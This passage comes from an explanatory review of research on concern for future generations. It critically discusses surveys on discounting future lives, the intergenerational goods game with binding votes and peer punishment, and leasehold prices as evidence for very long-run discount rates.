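| One life now | Ten lives in 100 years | 51.8% | 0.10 |
| Ten lives in 100 years | One life now | 42.7% | 0.09 |

When the number of future people rose from one to ten, the chance of success that participants required fell only from 58.4% to 51.8%, though it should have fallen much further. Participants seem to have compared the two percentages and largely ignored how many people each option would save. As a result, a future life appears to be worth 86% of a present life in one study and about 10% in the next, so neither figure can be a stable measure of how much people care about future people.

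The averages also leave out many participants, because they cover only people with a clear switching point at every delay (154 of 489 for the first row and 358 of 489 for the second). They still show a consistent direction. When the delay rose from 100 to 100,000 years, the chance required for a single future life rose from 58.4% to 65.5%. This is a modest increase for a delay a thousand times longer, and some of it may reflect doubt about the question itself. Law and colleagues raise the possibility that participants told to assume a 50% chance of saving someone in 100,000 years substituted a lower one.

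Two further studies tested whether doubt lowers concern. One group read that experts were at best 10% certain that present efforts could reduce future risks, and another read that experts were 90% certain. In the larger study, with 1,803 people, the 90% message raised participants' own certainty by 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). It raised their sense of moral obligation to future people by only 0.19 standard deviations and their support for legal reform by 0.24. The smaller study had found effects of similar size, but they were not statistically significant.

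So doubt about helping reduces concern, but a large change in doubt produced only a small change in concern. The sixth study reversed the test by trying to raise concern first, and Law and colleagues concluded that perceived certainty drives concern rather than the other way round. That helps to rule out the possibility that people claim to be uncertain merely to excuse not caring. Doubt still leaves most of the variation in concern unexplained.

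### Distance from people and distance in time

Social distance is another possible source of that variation. Schelling and Greene argued on theoretical grounds that people favour nearer generations because they feel closer to them, and that delay itself matters less. *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment* (Law, Amormino and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other with 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries.

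The students answered questions about future generations and completed separate measures of temporal discounting, the impatience described in the previous section, and social discounting, the tendency to give less weight to people who are more socially distant. Students who discounted less on either measure gave future people more weight and expressed more concern for them, but social discounting was the better predictor.

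This fits an earlier report by Cropper and colleagues that people who discounted money most heavily also placed less weight on future lives. Impatience does carry over to some extent, but a researcher would learn more about how someone will treat people born in 2150 by asking how they treat strangers today than by offering them a choice between $100 now and $110 later.

The study is a working paper, and its participants were all students, who are younger than most voters. It measured only correlations, so Law and colleagues cannot say whether making future people feel closer would lead people to give them more weight. The British survey hints that it might, since respondents were generous to generations described in terms of their own families, but the comparison is rough because the British and American questions differed in many other ways.

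### What holds when the wording changes

Cropper and colleagues found it "comforting" that the public appeared to agree with discounting future lives, and at about the same rate as money. Later surveys suggest that this agreement resulted from how the question was asked. A life 100 years away counts for about 2% of a present life in the pollution survey, and for 9% to 86% in the studies with stated odds. If a government took its discount rate from such answers, the survey's design would in effect determine the rate.

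The wording of the question even affects whether most people favor present lives over future ones. Most give less weight to later lives when the question specifies a date, but when it refers to their children's and grandchildren's generations, most choose a policy that treats those generations at least as well as their own.

The effect of age is more consistent. Older respondents favoured the present more in the American surveys, where each decade of age added about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly discount rate at delays of 25 years or more. The same pattern appeared in every version of the British questions, for floods as well as lives. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the same tendency when the later beneficiaries would live 500 years from now. Nobody alive today could expect to benefit that far ahead,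 so self-interest cannot fully explain it. But the effect is small, and surveys taken at one time cannot show whether people change as they age or whether older generations have always thought this way.

Respondents also continue to disagree with one another. Cropper and colleagues found large groups who favored saving present lives over almost any number of future lives, and a minority who put the future first, so a single average discount rate describes neither group well. In Britain, more than a fifth of respondents chose a policy that would do nothing for their own generation.

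Hypothetical choices are better for making comparisons than for measuring how much people care. When researchers randomly assign people different odds or wording, the difference in their answers shows the effect of that change, even if neither answer reveals a settled preference. None of these questions asked respondents to give anything up. The programmes cost the same and the government paid, so the answers show how people would divide a benefit between generations, not what they would sacrifice to provide one. Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024), in *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, registered an experiment in which the choices would have real consequences: respondents would decide how many meals and how much clean water a donation would provide now or in twenty years.

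## Surveys of how far people's moral concern reaches and what they would pay

Researchers can also ask how many generations should count, without making people choose between lives at two dates. Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy tradition in North America holds that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is 175 years ahead, slightly further than the fishing-town resident's hope for people 150 years from now.

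*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared this principle with the beliefs of 3,876 Americans. The participants in its five studies were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys.

### How many generations should count

In one study, 603 people read that protecting the world for future generations is a "universal value that most people share", and that people differ only in how many generations they think about. They then typed how many generations society should have in mind when it makes collective decisions. Another 593 people answered the same question about governments making laws. The researchers classified people as having impartial concern if their concern for future people was strong and did not fall for those further in the future.

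| Question | Group | Average number of generations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's decisions | Without impartial concern (463 people) | 9.0 | 17.3 |
| Society's decisions | With impartial concern (116) | 18.9 | 31.5 |
| Government's decisions | Without impartial concern (490) | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| Government's decisions | With impartial concern (91) | 14.1 | 25.0 |

An average of nine generations is 225 years, but the standard deviations are so large that the average is a poor guide to what a typical person believes. Answers can't be below zero, so a standard deviation nearly twice the average means that some were very large. If 95 of every 100 people answered 5 and the other five answered 85, the average would be 9 and the standard deviation 17, almost exactly as in the top row, even though 95% of people would be looking only 125 years ahead. The real answers were surely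 more varied. In the government study, Law and colleagues regarded answers above 100 as possible outliers, and their averages cover 581 of the 593 participants, so they may already have excluded the most extreme answers.

Another problem is that the questions open by calling the obligation universal, which may make people feel awkward typing zero. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked 499 Americans nearly the same questions without that opening and capped answers at 50. The averages among all participants were higher than in the 2025 studies, even though both changes might be expected to lower them. They were 16.8 generations for society and 15.6 for government, compared with about 10.9 and 9.3 in the 2025 studies when both groups are combined.

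The word "universal" therefore probably did not produce the high averages by itself. Other features of the 2026 survey may have raised them, such as asking people to rate each of the next 50 generations, which could make large numbers seem normal. The average can rise by more than half from one survey to the next, so few Americans are likely to have a definite number in mind. Most seem to believe that several generations should count, and to answer with whatever number seems reasonable in the context of the survey.

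### Where concern runs out

The 2025 studies also measured how concern declines from one generation to the next. Participants rated their moral concern for the present generation and each of the next 50 on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (the highest), where 1 meant the fringes of concern.

Among people without impartial concern, the average score stayed above 1 for seven generations and fell to 0.92 for the eighth. Law and colleagues describe this as near-zero concern beyond the seventh generation and say it matches the Haudenosaunee principle. But the number seven depends on using 1 as the cut-off, and a score of 1 still means some moral regard, with 0.92 only just below it. By other measures in the same paper, participants felt at least some concern for about 30 generations, and concern came close to zero only after about 50, or 1,250 years. When they had to divide 100 points of concern between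 generations, they gave more than half to the present one.

The researchers then tried to extend this horizon. Some participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail that a child would later walk along, and said whether they would pick up the pieces. They read that it does not matter whether the child would be cut in a week or a century, that future lives have as much value as present ones, and that people today have a duty to protect them. Finally, they spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do for later generations.

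Law and colleagues report that concern extended 250 years ahead in the comparison group and 1,000 years in the group that did the exercise, but these figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The exercise moved the point at which a person's concern reached zero 0.39 standard deviations further into the future. In the 2026 survey, which used the same scale, one standard deviation was about 21 generations, so the shift would be about eight generations, or 200 years. The figures of 250 and 1,000 years seem to mark where each group's average concern fell below a cut-off. When average concern declines slowly with distance into the future, a small rise in everyone's scores moves that point much further ahead.

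The comparison group did no reading or writing. Participants in the other group gave their ratings soon after reading what they ought to believe, so some may have repeated the lesson without changing their minds. These participants' concern for the present generation also rose, which could mean that caring about the future does not reduce concern for the present, or that people give higher ratings after a moral exercise.

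### People whose concern does not fall with distance

Researchers identify impartial concern using seven statements, such as that we should always keep future generations in view. Respondents rate their agreement from 0 to 100 for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now, with all four dates on one screen. They count as impartial if they score above 75 for the nearest date and no lower for any later one.

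By this definition, between 16% and 23% of participants in the 2025 studies had impartial concern. The share depends on the rule, which includes someone who scores 76 at every date but excludes someone whose score falls from 95 to 94. When the questionnaire's developers added dates 100 and 500 years away and required a score of at least 75 at all six dates, 17% qualified.

Showing the dates together also affects the answers. In an early version, which used a seven-point scale, participants rated one date before seeing the others. Average concern was 6.10 among those who began with people 100 years away and 6.05 among those who began with people 10,000 years away, a difference that chance could easily explain. Concern fell only when the same person went on to rate several dates. The developers put all the dates on one screen to make such differences visible. Many of the remaining four-fifths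 might therefore express just as much concern for distant people if they weren't asked to compare.

The classification predicts some behaviour. In a later test, participants could search pages of numbers for particular digits, and each completed page earned 10 to 30 cents for a charity that aims to protect future generations. People with impartial concern completed an average of 3.3 pages, compared with 2.1 for the others.

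Concern for future generations also seems to be a lasting trait. *Toward a psychology of intergenerational futures thinking* reports two studies that followed people for 12 months and found that both general concern for future generations and impartial concern were highly stable. People with more general concern later reported more collective action on behalf of the future, but no more charitable giving overall. The stability shows that the questionnaire measures something durable, but this could partly be a habit of agreeing with statements that sound noble.

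Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that people with high concern for the far future also gave more moral regard to present people, including those outside their own groups, and to nature. This association runs counter to critics' worry that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, draws concern away from people who need help now.

### Future people rank below present strangers

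A person can care about someone who will live 700 years from now and still put almost everyone alive today first. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* (2026) found across 15 studies that future generations received less moral concern than groups that usually receive little, such as human outgroups, animals and plants. The ranking held whether participants could give unlimited concern or had to divide a fixed amount, and also among people with impartial concern.

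A survey of 791 Americans by the developers of the impartial-concern questionnaire shows the size of the difference more clearly. On the scale from 0 to 3, people without impartial concern gave future generations an average of 0.89 and present outgroups 1.56, even though the outgroups included a murderer. People with impartial concern gave 1.51 and 1.81. Given 100 points to divide, people with impartial concern gave about 8 to future generations and 61 to family, friends and others close to them. "Impartial" therefore refers to how they treat different future dates, since they still favor the people close to them over future generations.

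The future generations in that survey lived between 100 and 1,000,000 years ahead, so we can infer little from their low average about how people value those born in the next few decades. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Moral Future-Thinking* that people grant less moral standing to those further away in time, and that the drop is steeper for socially close people than for strangers. This fits the argument that people care more about nearer generations because they feel closer to them. Someone who would be family today becomes a stranger when placed centuries away, and so loses more closeness than someone who would be a stranger today.

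### Less distress at later suffering

Emotion may help explain why future people rank so low. Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, asked 399 people to imagine a woman breaking her ankle while jogging. Half read that it happened that year and half that it happened 25 years later. Those who read about the later accident felt 0.23 standard deviations less distress. The difference was 0.28 in a second experiment, in which the woman had trouble breathing.

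Coleman and DeSteno argue that participants expected Mary to feel the same pain at either date but cared less about it when it was in the future. The evidence that they expected equal pain is weaker than this implies. In both experiments, participants predicted slightly less pain in the future, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but a difference that large in the combined data would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. A further study that asked only about pain found no difference. At most, then, participants expected a little less pain, and their distress fell by more than that.

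Participants who had imagined Mary suffering in the future felt less distress for her, but they agreed more strongly that future people's well-being matters as much as that of people today (4.3 versus 3.8 on a seven-point scale).

The loss of empathy had only a small effect on giving. Coleman and DeSteno told 2,448 people that they could give some of a $20 bonus to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution. They described the beneficiaries as people living either now or 200 years from now. Participants gave an average of $10.50 for present people and $9.89 for future people, or 6% less. The researchers carried out the decisions of only five participants, so pledging $10 cost a person about two cents on average. Giving cost little in both groups, but most participants chose not to keep the whole bonus even though they could have.

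In the last experiment, some people spent 30 seconds picturing the face and sounds of a Mary living 200 years from now. Their empathy rose to the level that others felt for a present-day Mary. No group pictured the present-day Mary in the same detail, so the exercise may increase empathy for anyone, whenever they live.

### What Americans think other Americans believe

Few policies reflect concern for future generations, which is puzzling if that concern is common. The 2026 study by Law and colleagues tested one possible explanation, a perception gap in which people care more than others believe they do. A separate sample of 499 Americans guessed how the average American would answer each question.

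| Question | Average answer for oneself | Average guess about other Americans | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation at which moral concern reaches zero | 28.1 | 21.1 | 174 |
| Generations that society should consider | 16.8 | 13.3 | 89 |
| Generations that government should consider | 15.6 | 12.6 | 74 |

The researchers compared the guesses with the first sample's averages as if those averages were exact. Each gap is still about three standard errors or more after allowing for sampling error in both groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gaps are modest, though, between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation.

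Some of these underestimates also may not be mistakes. Answers about society ranged from 0 to 50, and their average and standard deviation were both close to 17. There were probably many low answers and fewer very high ones, which would put the typical American below the average. A respondent who pictured a typical American and guessed correctly would then appear to have underestimated.

Law and Syropoulos write in The Conversation that people rarely voice this concern in everyday conversation, media coverage or political debate, so others have little chance to notice it. The trials described later test whether correcting the gap changes what people do.

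### One per cent of income for the climate

The number of generations a person includes does not measure what they would give up. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey to ask about a cost, with nearly 130,000 people interviewed in 125 countries. Of the people it represents, 69% said they would contribute 1% of their income to fight global warming, and 89% wanted more political action. Clean Energy Wire reports that the share willing to contribute exceeded 80% in China and some other Asian countries, and was between 60% and 69% in Germany, Poland, Brazil and India.

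On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would contribute, and Our World in Data notes that the guesses were too low in every country. The gap of 26 percentage points seems to show that people widely underestimate each other, though a post on a University of Bath blog, *1% Giving* (2024), suggests that they may instead overestimate themselves. If many of the 69% would not actually pay, the guess of 43% could be closer to the truth.

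The same doubt applies to the American surveys about future generations. Law and colleagues reply that people are unlikely to feign concern to fit in when they believe others lack it. That is a reasonable answer about conformity, but a person who enjoys feeling more generous than average has a reason to claim concern because others seem to lack it.

The supplement to *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* offers a partial check by comparing people's answers about giving 1% of their income with real donations to a pro-climate charity in an earlier study of 2,000 Americans. This comparison can test whether people who say yes are more generous than people who say no, but it cannot establish that 69% of the world would give up 1% of their income, because a single donation by Americans is a different sacrifice from a regular contribution, especially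 in a poor country.

We also can't tell from the 1% question whom people want to protect. A 20-year-old may be thinking of her own old age, and a father of his children. Andre and colleagues found particularly high willingness to pay in countries that are more vulnerable to climate change, where people have the most to fear both for themselves and for their descendants. Concern for descendants does seem to be part of the reason people are willing to pay. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024) found that people who allocated more to later generations were considerably more likely to support costly climate policies. But that study told participants how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years, so it measured concern for future family more directly than concern for future strangers.

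To separate concern for the unborn from self-interest, a study must keep the cause the same and change only who benefits, as Coleman and DeSteno did with the air-pollution charity. Donations fell by only 6% when the beneficiaries lived 200 years in the future, too late for the donors or their children to gain. If the same held for climate action, people might be willing to pay most of what they would pay now even if no one alive today benefited. But a pledge with an expected cost of two cents is weak evidence for that, because 1% of a $50,000 income is $500 a year.

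## Group experiments in which one group leaves resources to the next

A pledge in a survey requires little sacrifice, but researchers can run games in which people give up real money for those who come after them. One group of players shares a stock of points, and what the next group can earn depends on how much the first group takes. The later players can neither repay nor punish the earlier ones, just as people alive in 150 years will be unable to reward the residents of the fishing town.

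### Five players and 100 units

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game and ran it online with American participants. Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units. Each decides alone how many units to take, from 0 to 20. If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 and five new players face the same decision. If they take more, the pool is left empty and every later generation earns nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow, so a game lasts five generations on average.

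Players received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to $1 more from the pool, so each unit was worth five cents. A player who cares only about money should take 20 units, since the others in her generation can't affect her earnings. Taking 10, an equal share of the 50 units, earns her 50 cents less. But restraint produces more over several generations. Five generations that each take 50 units earn 250 in total, while a first generation that takes everything earns 100 and leaves nothing.

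Hauser and colleagues classed 68% of players as cooperators because they took 10 units or fewer. The pools still collapsed almost immediately. Two of the 20 pools ended by chance after one generation. The second generation found a full pool in only four of the other 18. Two pools lasted until the third generation, and none lasted until the fourth.

In most groups, a minority who took far more than 10 units emptied the pool. Judging the players by that result would make them seem much more selfish than they were, just as it would be a mistake to infer from an emptied lake that the residents were impatient.

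### Why a binding vote works

In another version of the game, each of the five players proposed an amount for everyone to take, and all of them then took the median (the middle amount). All 20 pools survived until their games ended. The median rule could also be a model for setting an AI system's aims.

Self-interest cannot explain this, because only later groups gain from restraint. In most games about shared resources, a selfish player votes for restraint because she gains when the others hold back. Here she would propose taking 20 units, and five selfish players would empty the pool with or without a vote. Voting preserves the pool only if most players are already willing to hold back.

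Voting can keep a group within the limit more often even if its members are no more likely to cooperate. Suppose each of five players has a 68% chance of cooperating, independently of the others, and that cooperators choose 10 units and everyone else chooses 20. Without a vote, a single player who takes 20 breaks the limit, so all five must cooperate, and the chance of that is 0.68^5, or about 15%. Under the vote, three cooperators are enough to make the median 10. The chance of having at least three is about 81% (32% for exactly three, 34% for exactly four and 15% for all five).

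The 15% figure is close to the result without a vote, when four of the 20 first generations stayed within the limit. But 81% is too low to explain why every pool survived under the vote. If each generation had an 81% chance of staying within the limit, a pool would survive five generations only about a third of the time. Voting also changed what players chose, with 88% proposing 10 units or fewer.

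| Chance that each player cooperates | All five cooperate | At least three of five cooperate | Pool survives five generations of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% | 35% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% | 93% |

Without a binding vote, even 88% cooperation would keep a generation within the limit only about half the time.

Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise in cooperation to people who will make a sacrifice if they expect others to do the same. Without a vote, such a player has to expect all four of the others to limit what they take, but with a vote she needs only two of them to do so. She also can't earn less than a greedier member of her group under the vote, because everyone takes the same amount.

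The vote also reduces how much a player can expect to give up by being generous. Without a vote, a player who takes 10 units instead of 20 gives up 10 units for certain. If the other four each cooperate with a probability of 68%, her sacrifice saves the pool only 21% of the time. With a vote, her proposal changes the outcome only when the other four are split two against two, which happens about 28% of the time. Proposing 10 therefore loses her 2.8 units on average, and she gives up units only when doing so saves the pool. So the 88% rate of voting for restraint is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice than the 68% rate of taking less without a vote.

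Voting also worked fairly well when Hauser and colleagues made restraint harder or less useful. When they lowered the limit to 30 units, an equal share was only 6 of the 20 units a player could take, but 71% of generations still received a full pool and stayed within the limit, compared with 6% in the original game without a vote. When they instead cut the chance of a further generation from 80% to 60%, 89% did so.

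### Weaker ways to restrain a minority

A fishing town can vote for a catch limit, but boats from the next town may ignore it. Hauser and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which three players each had to take the median of the amounts they proposed, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing that median. If the three settled on 10 units each, the other two could take at most 20 between them without pushing the group over its 50-unit limit.

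This partial vote kept 70% of pools full after the first generation, but over all generations only 32% of groups received a full pool and stayed within the limit. To estimate longer-term survival, the researchers simulated 10,000 pools under each rule by drawing at random from players' actual decisions. After 15 generations, 84% of pools survived under the full vote and 1.5% under the partial vote. This is equivalent to losing about 1% of the remaining pools in each generation under the full vote and about 25% under the partial vote.

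Where no authority can make everyone obey a vote, people might still punish those who take too much. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested this with 420 students at two German universities. Each session had twelve students in four groups of three. Each member of the first group received €10 and decided how much to put into a group account, which paid nothing back. If the three contributed at least €15 in total, each member of the second group received €10 and faced the same decision. Otherwise the game ended and the remaining groups earned nothing. The fourth group made no decision, and its members received €5 each if the third group met the target.

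In about half the sessions, players could see what the others in their group had contributed and pay €1 to take €3 from one of them, up to twice per person. They could punish only members of their own group.

| | Sessions without punishment (17) | Sessions with punishment (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Second group received money | 29% | 56% |
| Third group received money | 12% | 28% |
| Fourth group received money | 0% | 17% |
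| Players who contributed €5 or more | 68% | 79% |

A modest change in how often individuals cooperate can produce these differences. With three players deciding independently, individual cooperation rates of 68% and 79% mean that all three cooperate 31% and 49% of the time. These figures are fairly close to the 29% and 56% of first groups that met the target.

The evidence that punishment works is weaker than it looks in the table. The rise from 68% to 79% was not statistically significant. Lohse and Waichman report a significant improvement when they count every later group, but this method counts a session that fails at the start as three failures, although only one group made a decision. When they included only groups that received money and compared how often the next group also received money, the difference was borderline (p = 0.057). Average earnings also did not rise significantly,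 because the cost of the fines offset the gains from cooperation.

The fines suggest that the people who paid to impose them felt a duty to leave something for strangers in later groups. When a first group missed the target, 42% of its members paid to punish someone, although one member's low contribution took nothing from the others in the group. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than 90% of those who explained a punishment mentioned fairness to later groups. But they imposed the fines after their group had failed, so punishment could help later groups only if the threat of it changed contributions.

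### When nobody knows the exact limit

Players in these games knew exactly how much they could take, whereas the residents of a fishing town can only estimate how many fish they can take without depleting the lake. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the Intergenerational Goods Game online with 415 participants and a limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, and others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. The table shows how many groups stayed within 40 units.

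| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each player decides alone | 2 of 12 groups (17%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Binding median vote | 28 of 32 (88%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |

Voting helped greatly in both cases. Uncertainty made little difference to groups that voted, but there were so few groups that the results are also compatible with a drop of about 20 percentage points.

Without a vote, uncertainty about the limit did change how individuals played. Fewer took exactly 8 units, their equal share of 40. More took either 6 or fewer, which would be safe even if the limit were 30, or 10, which would be safe only if it were 50. Balmford and colleagues classify anyone who took more than 8 as a defector, but some who took 10 may have been optimistic about the limit rather than indifferent to later players.

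As in the original experiment, more players cooperated when they voted. The share rose from 52% to 76% with a known limit, and from 48% to about 64% with an uncertain one. To separate this change in behaviour from the effect of the rule, Balmford and colleagues took the choices of players who had no vote and simulated what would have happened if each group had followed its median choice. With a known limit, this raised the share of groups that stayed within the limit from 19% to 33%, compared with 90% when players really voted. With an uncertain limit, it raised the share from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% for real votes. The rule alone therefore produced about a fifth of the improvement when players knew the limit and about two-thirds when they did not. Balmford and colleagues concluded that voting works both through the rule and by changing what people choose.

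The proportions are based on very few people. Only two pools without a vote reached a second generation when the limit was known, so the simulation used the decisions of ten players for every generation after the first. Applying the original game's simple calculation to the 52% who cooperated gives a success rate of about 54% for groups under the median rule, instead of 33%. Both effects appear real, but the experiment can't establish how much each contributes.

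### A chance of inheriting the pool

Another approach is to keep the rules and try to make more players want to hold back, for example by giving them a personal stake in the next round. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 430 students in Singapore. Groups of five shared 100 points, each worth 50 Singapore cents. If a group took more than half, the pool refilled to only 70 points instead of 100. The researchers told half the groups that they had a 50% chance of inheriting their own pool.

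Of the students who might inherit the pool, 46% took 10 points or fewer, compared with 36% of the others. A purely selfish player had little reason to respond even that much, because holding back meant giving up 10 points now to avoid an expected loss of 3. Overuse would remove 30 points from the next pool, or 6 per player, and these students had a 50% chance of bearing that loss.

The increase was also far too small to sustain the pool. All but one of the 86 groups took too much. The students then played a five-round version in which they could see how much their group had taken so far. Only 8% took 10 points or fewer. Watching others deplete the pool probably discouraged people from holding back.

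In sessions where the researchers played recordings of people chatting in a café, the chance of inheriting the pool made students take more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the noise made players imagine a large crowd sharing the resource and lose hope of preserving it. If so, the noise should have most discouraged self-interested students who might inherit the pool. A comparison made after the experiment found a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. Each combination of conditions included only 14 or 15 groups, so the result needs to be replicated before it is used to design environmental campaigns.

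### Speaking for the next player

Researchers in Japan have used a different game, the intergenerational sustainability dilemma, in which a single player or a group of three chooses between two options. In one version, the first player can take 3,600 points (option A) or 2,700 (option B). If she takes B, the next player has the same choice. If she takes A, both of the next player's options shrink by 900, to 2,700 and 1,800. The reduction is permanent, so taking the extra 900 points leaves every later player with 900 fewer.

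In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) gave the one-person version to 97 students at a Japanese university. Each student decided what to do in 36 situations, which differed in what earlier players had done and how many more times players could choose A before nothing was left. Only one situation was real and determined the student's pay, but students couldn't tell which.

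Before each decision, 42 of the students imagined being the next player and said what they would want the current player to choose. They then chose the sustainable option in 44.5% of their own decisions, compared with 33.7% for the other 55 students.

Each student made 36 decisions, so the experiment produced nearly 3,500 choices from fewer than 100 people. When Shahen and colleagues compared students instead of single choices, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072). The students in the group without the exercise also happened, by chance, to be more generous, as measured by a separate task in which they divided money with a stranger. In an analysis that adjusted for this and for repeated choices by the same person, the effect was about 16 percentage points and clearly significant.

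The exercise of imagining the next player's position made the most difference when the resource was close to exhaustion. Without it, the estimated chance of a sustainable choice fell from 41% when there was plenty left to 27% when there was very little, but with it the chance stayed at about 45%. People seem inclined to give up on a resource that others have nearly destroyed, and the exercise may counteract that.

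It is less clear that the exercise makes people care more. A student who has just asked the current player to choose B may feel inconsistent if she then chooses A. Shahen and colleagues suggest this discomfort as a possible explanation, along with increased empathy. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and it did not test whether the effect lasts.

Other ways of representing future people have had mixed results. Shahen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three students made more sustainable choices when one member acted as a deputy for future generations. Shahrier and colleagues found that having a deputy did not help among the general public in Bangladesh, but that imagining the next generation's position did. Some Japanese towns have since used similar exercises in planning.

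### Whose successors benefit

*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (Imada, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) varied who the next player would be to test directly whether feeling closer to future people leads anyone to treat them better. The surveys of students in 12 countries could not show this.

In the first of two studies, 1,393 people chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and the researchers sorted them into two groups by taste. The participants then played the dilemma game with the same payoffs of 3,600 and 2,700 points. Each was told that the next player was in their own group, told that the next player was in the other group, or told nothing about the next player's group. The second study asked 1,781 people in Japan to imagine playing the game before a Japanese player, a Chinese player or someone of unknown nationality.

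| Next player | Sustainable choices, groups based on taste in art | Sustainable choices, groups based on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 58% | 54% |
| Unknown | 49% | 42% |
| Other group | 41% | 27% |

Imada and colleagues assigned the next player's group at random, so these differences show that closeness affects how people treat their successors, even when it comes only from a shared taste in painting. The low figures in the bottom row are unusual, since people in ordinary cooperation games rarely treat members of another group worse than strangers. Imada and colleagues suggest that people may do so here because they have complete power over successors who cannot respond, but they did not test this.

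Participants who expected a successor from their own group also said they felt more responsible for future players, which could explain their restraint. But they reported this after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it.

Imada and colleagues infer that campaigns about climate damage in distant countries could backfire, and that describing the future of people's own communities may work better. Their experiments did not include a message saying that a choice would affect everyone. A campaign that appeals to group loyalty would also do little for a problem like climate change if much of the harm falls on people in other countries.

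### From five players to a country

In all these games, the "next generation" consists of other participants. Hauser and colleagues recruited their groups one after another, and the German students sat in the same session as their successors. The games therefore capture the one-way influence that present people have over future people but not the long delay, so leaving 50 units for another online worker doesn't show how a player would treat someone born in 2150. The 80% chance of another generation also leaves a 20% risk that nobody will benefit, which gives players a reason to leave less that is separate from pure time preference.

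The sacrifices were also small. Cooperating cost 50 cents in the original game and about €5 in Germany. In the study with the paintings, the researchers paid only one participant in ten, so the sustainable choice cost less than five pence on average. The original experiment also excluded the roughly half of participants who failed either of two tests of the rules, so the published cooperation rates describe only people who understood a fairly complicated game.

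Every voter in these experiments gave up the same amount, but closing the spawning grounds would cost a fishing family much more than a shopkeeper. Real voters may also disagree about whether the resource is in danger. The games show that a willing majority can protect later groups if it has the power to bind everyone, but an electorate facing unequal losses might not contain such a majority.

Hauser and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 128 countries and found that more democratic ones scored higher on an index of energy sustainability. Democracy accounted for 36% of the variation in scores, and the link remained after controlling for national income, inequality, corruption and other factors. The index also rewards secure and affordable energy, which has little to do with sacrifice for the future. Democracy accounted for 21% of the variation in the environmental component alone.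 Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that both figures are correlations. Something they did not measure, such as trust between citizens, could make countries both more democratic and more careful with resources.

Balmford and colleagues note that democracy is common but progress on climate change has been slow. One reason may be that a country's voters can bind only their own country. Hauser and colleagues compare the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, to the partial vote in their experiment, in which three players agreed on a limit and the other two took as much as they wanted.

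## House prices, bequests and other choices with real stakes

In the games, leaving something for the next group cost a player a few euros at most. People commit far more money when they buy a home or write a will, and both decisions can involve property that will outlast them. Economists have studied property prices and inheritances to learn how much people value the distant future.

Very few asset prices show what buyers would pay for income a century from now. The US Office of Management and Budget, which tells federal agencies how to discount, wrote that "for extremely long time periods no comparable private rates exist". Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, tried to estimate such a rate from the leases on British and Singaporean homes.

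### Pricing rent that starts in 100 years

In England and Wales, a buyer can own a flat permanently, as a freehold, or buy a lease for a fixed term, commonly 99, 125 or 999 years. A leaseholder pays almost the whole cost at the start and can live in the flat, let it, or sell the remaining years. When the lease ends, the flat returns to the freeholder. Singapore has a similar system, with terms of 99 or 999 years.

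For the next 100 years, a freehold gives its owner much the same benefits as a 100-year lease on an identical flat. If the freehold costs more, the difference is what buyers will pay now for the use of the flat after year 100.

Suppose the flat earns a yearly rent of D, which grows at a rate g, and buyers discount future rent at a higher rate r. Rent that arrives s years from now will have grown to D × exp(gs), and discounting multiplies it by exp(−rs), so it is worth D × exp(−(r − g)s) today. (The exponential is the continuous version of the compound-interest formula used earlier.) Adding up these values for every future year gives the price of the freehold:

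freehold price = D ÷ (r − g)

The leaseholder misses all the rent after year T. By then the yearly rent will be D × exp(gT), so a freehold starting in year T will be worth D × exp(gT) ÷ (r − g). Discounting that sum back to today multiplies it by exp(−rT). Dividing the result by the freehold price gives the fraction by which the lease should be cheaper:

price gap = exp(−(r − g)T)

Giglio and colleagues estimated that rents grow by at most 0.7% a year after inflation, and used 6.5% as a cautious figure for the average yearly return on housing. With those values, r − g is 5.8%, so a 100-year lease should sell for exp(−5.8), or 0.3%, less than permanent ownership. On a flat worth £300,000, the difference is only about £900.

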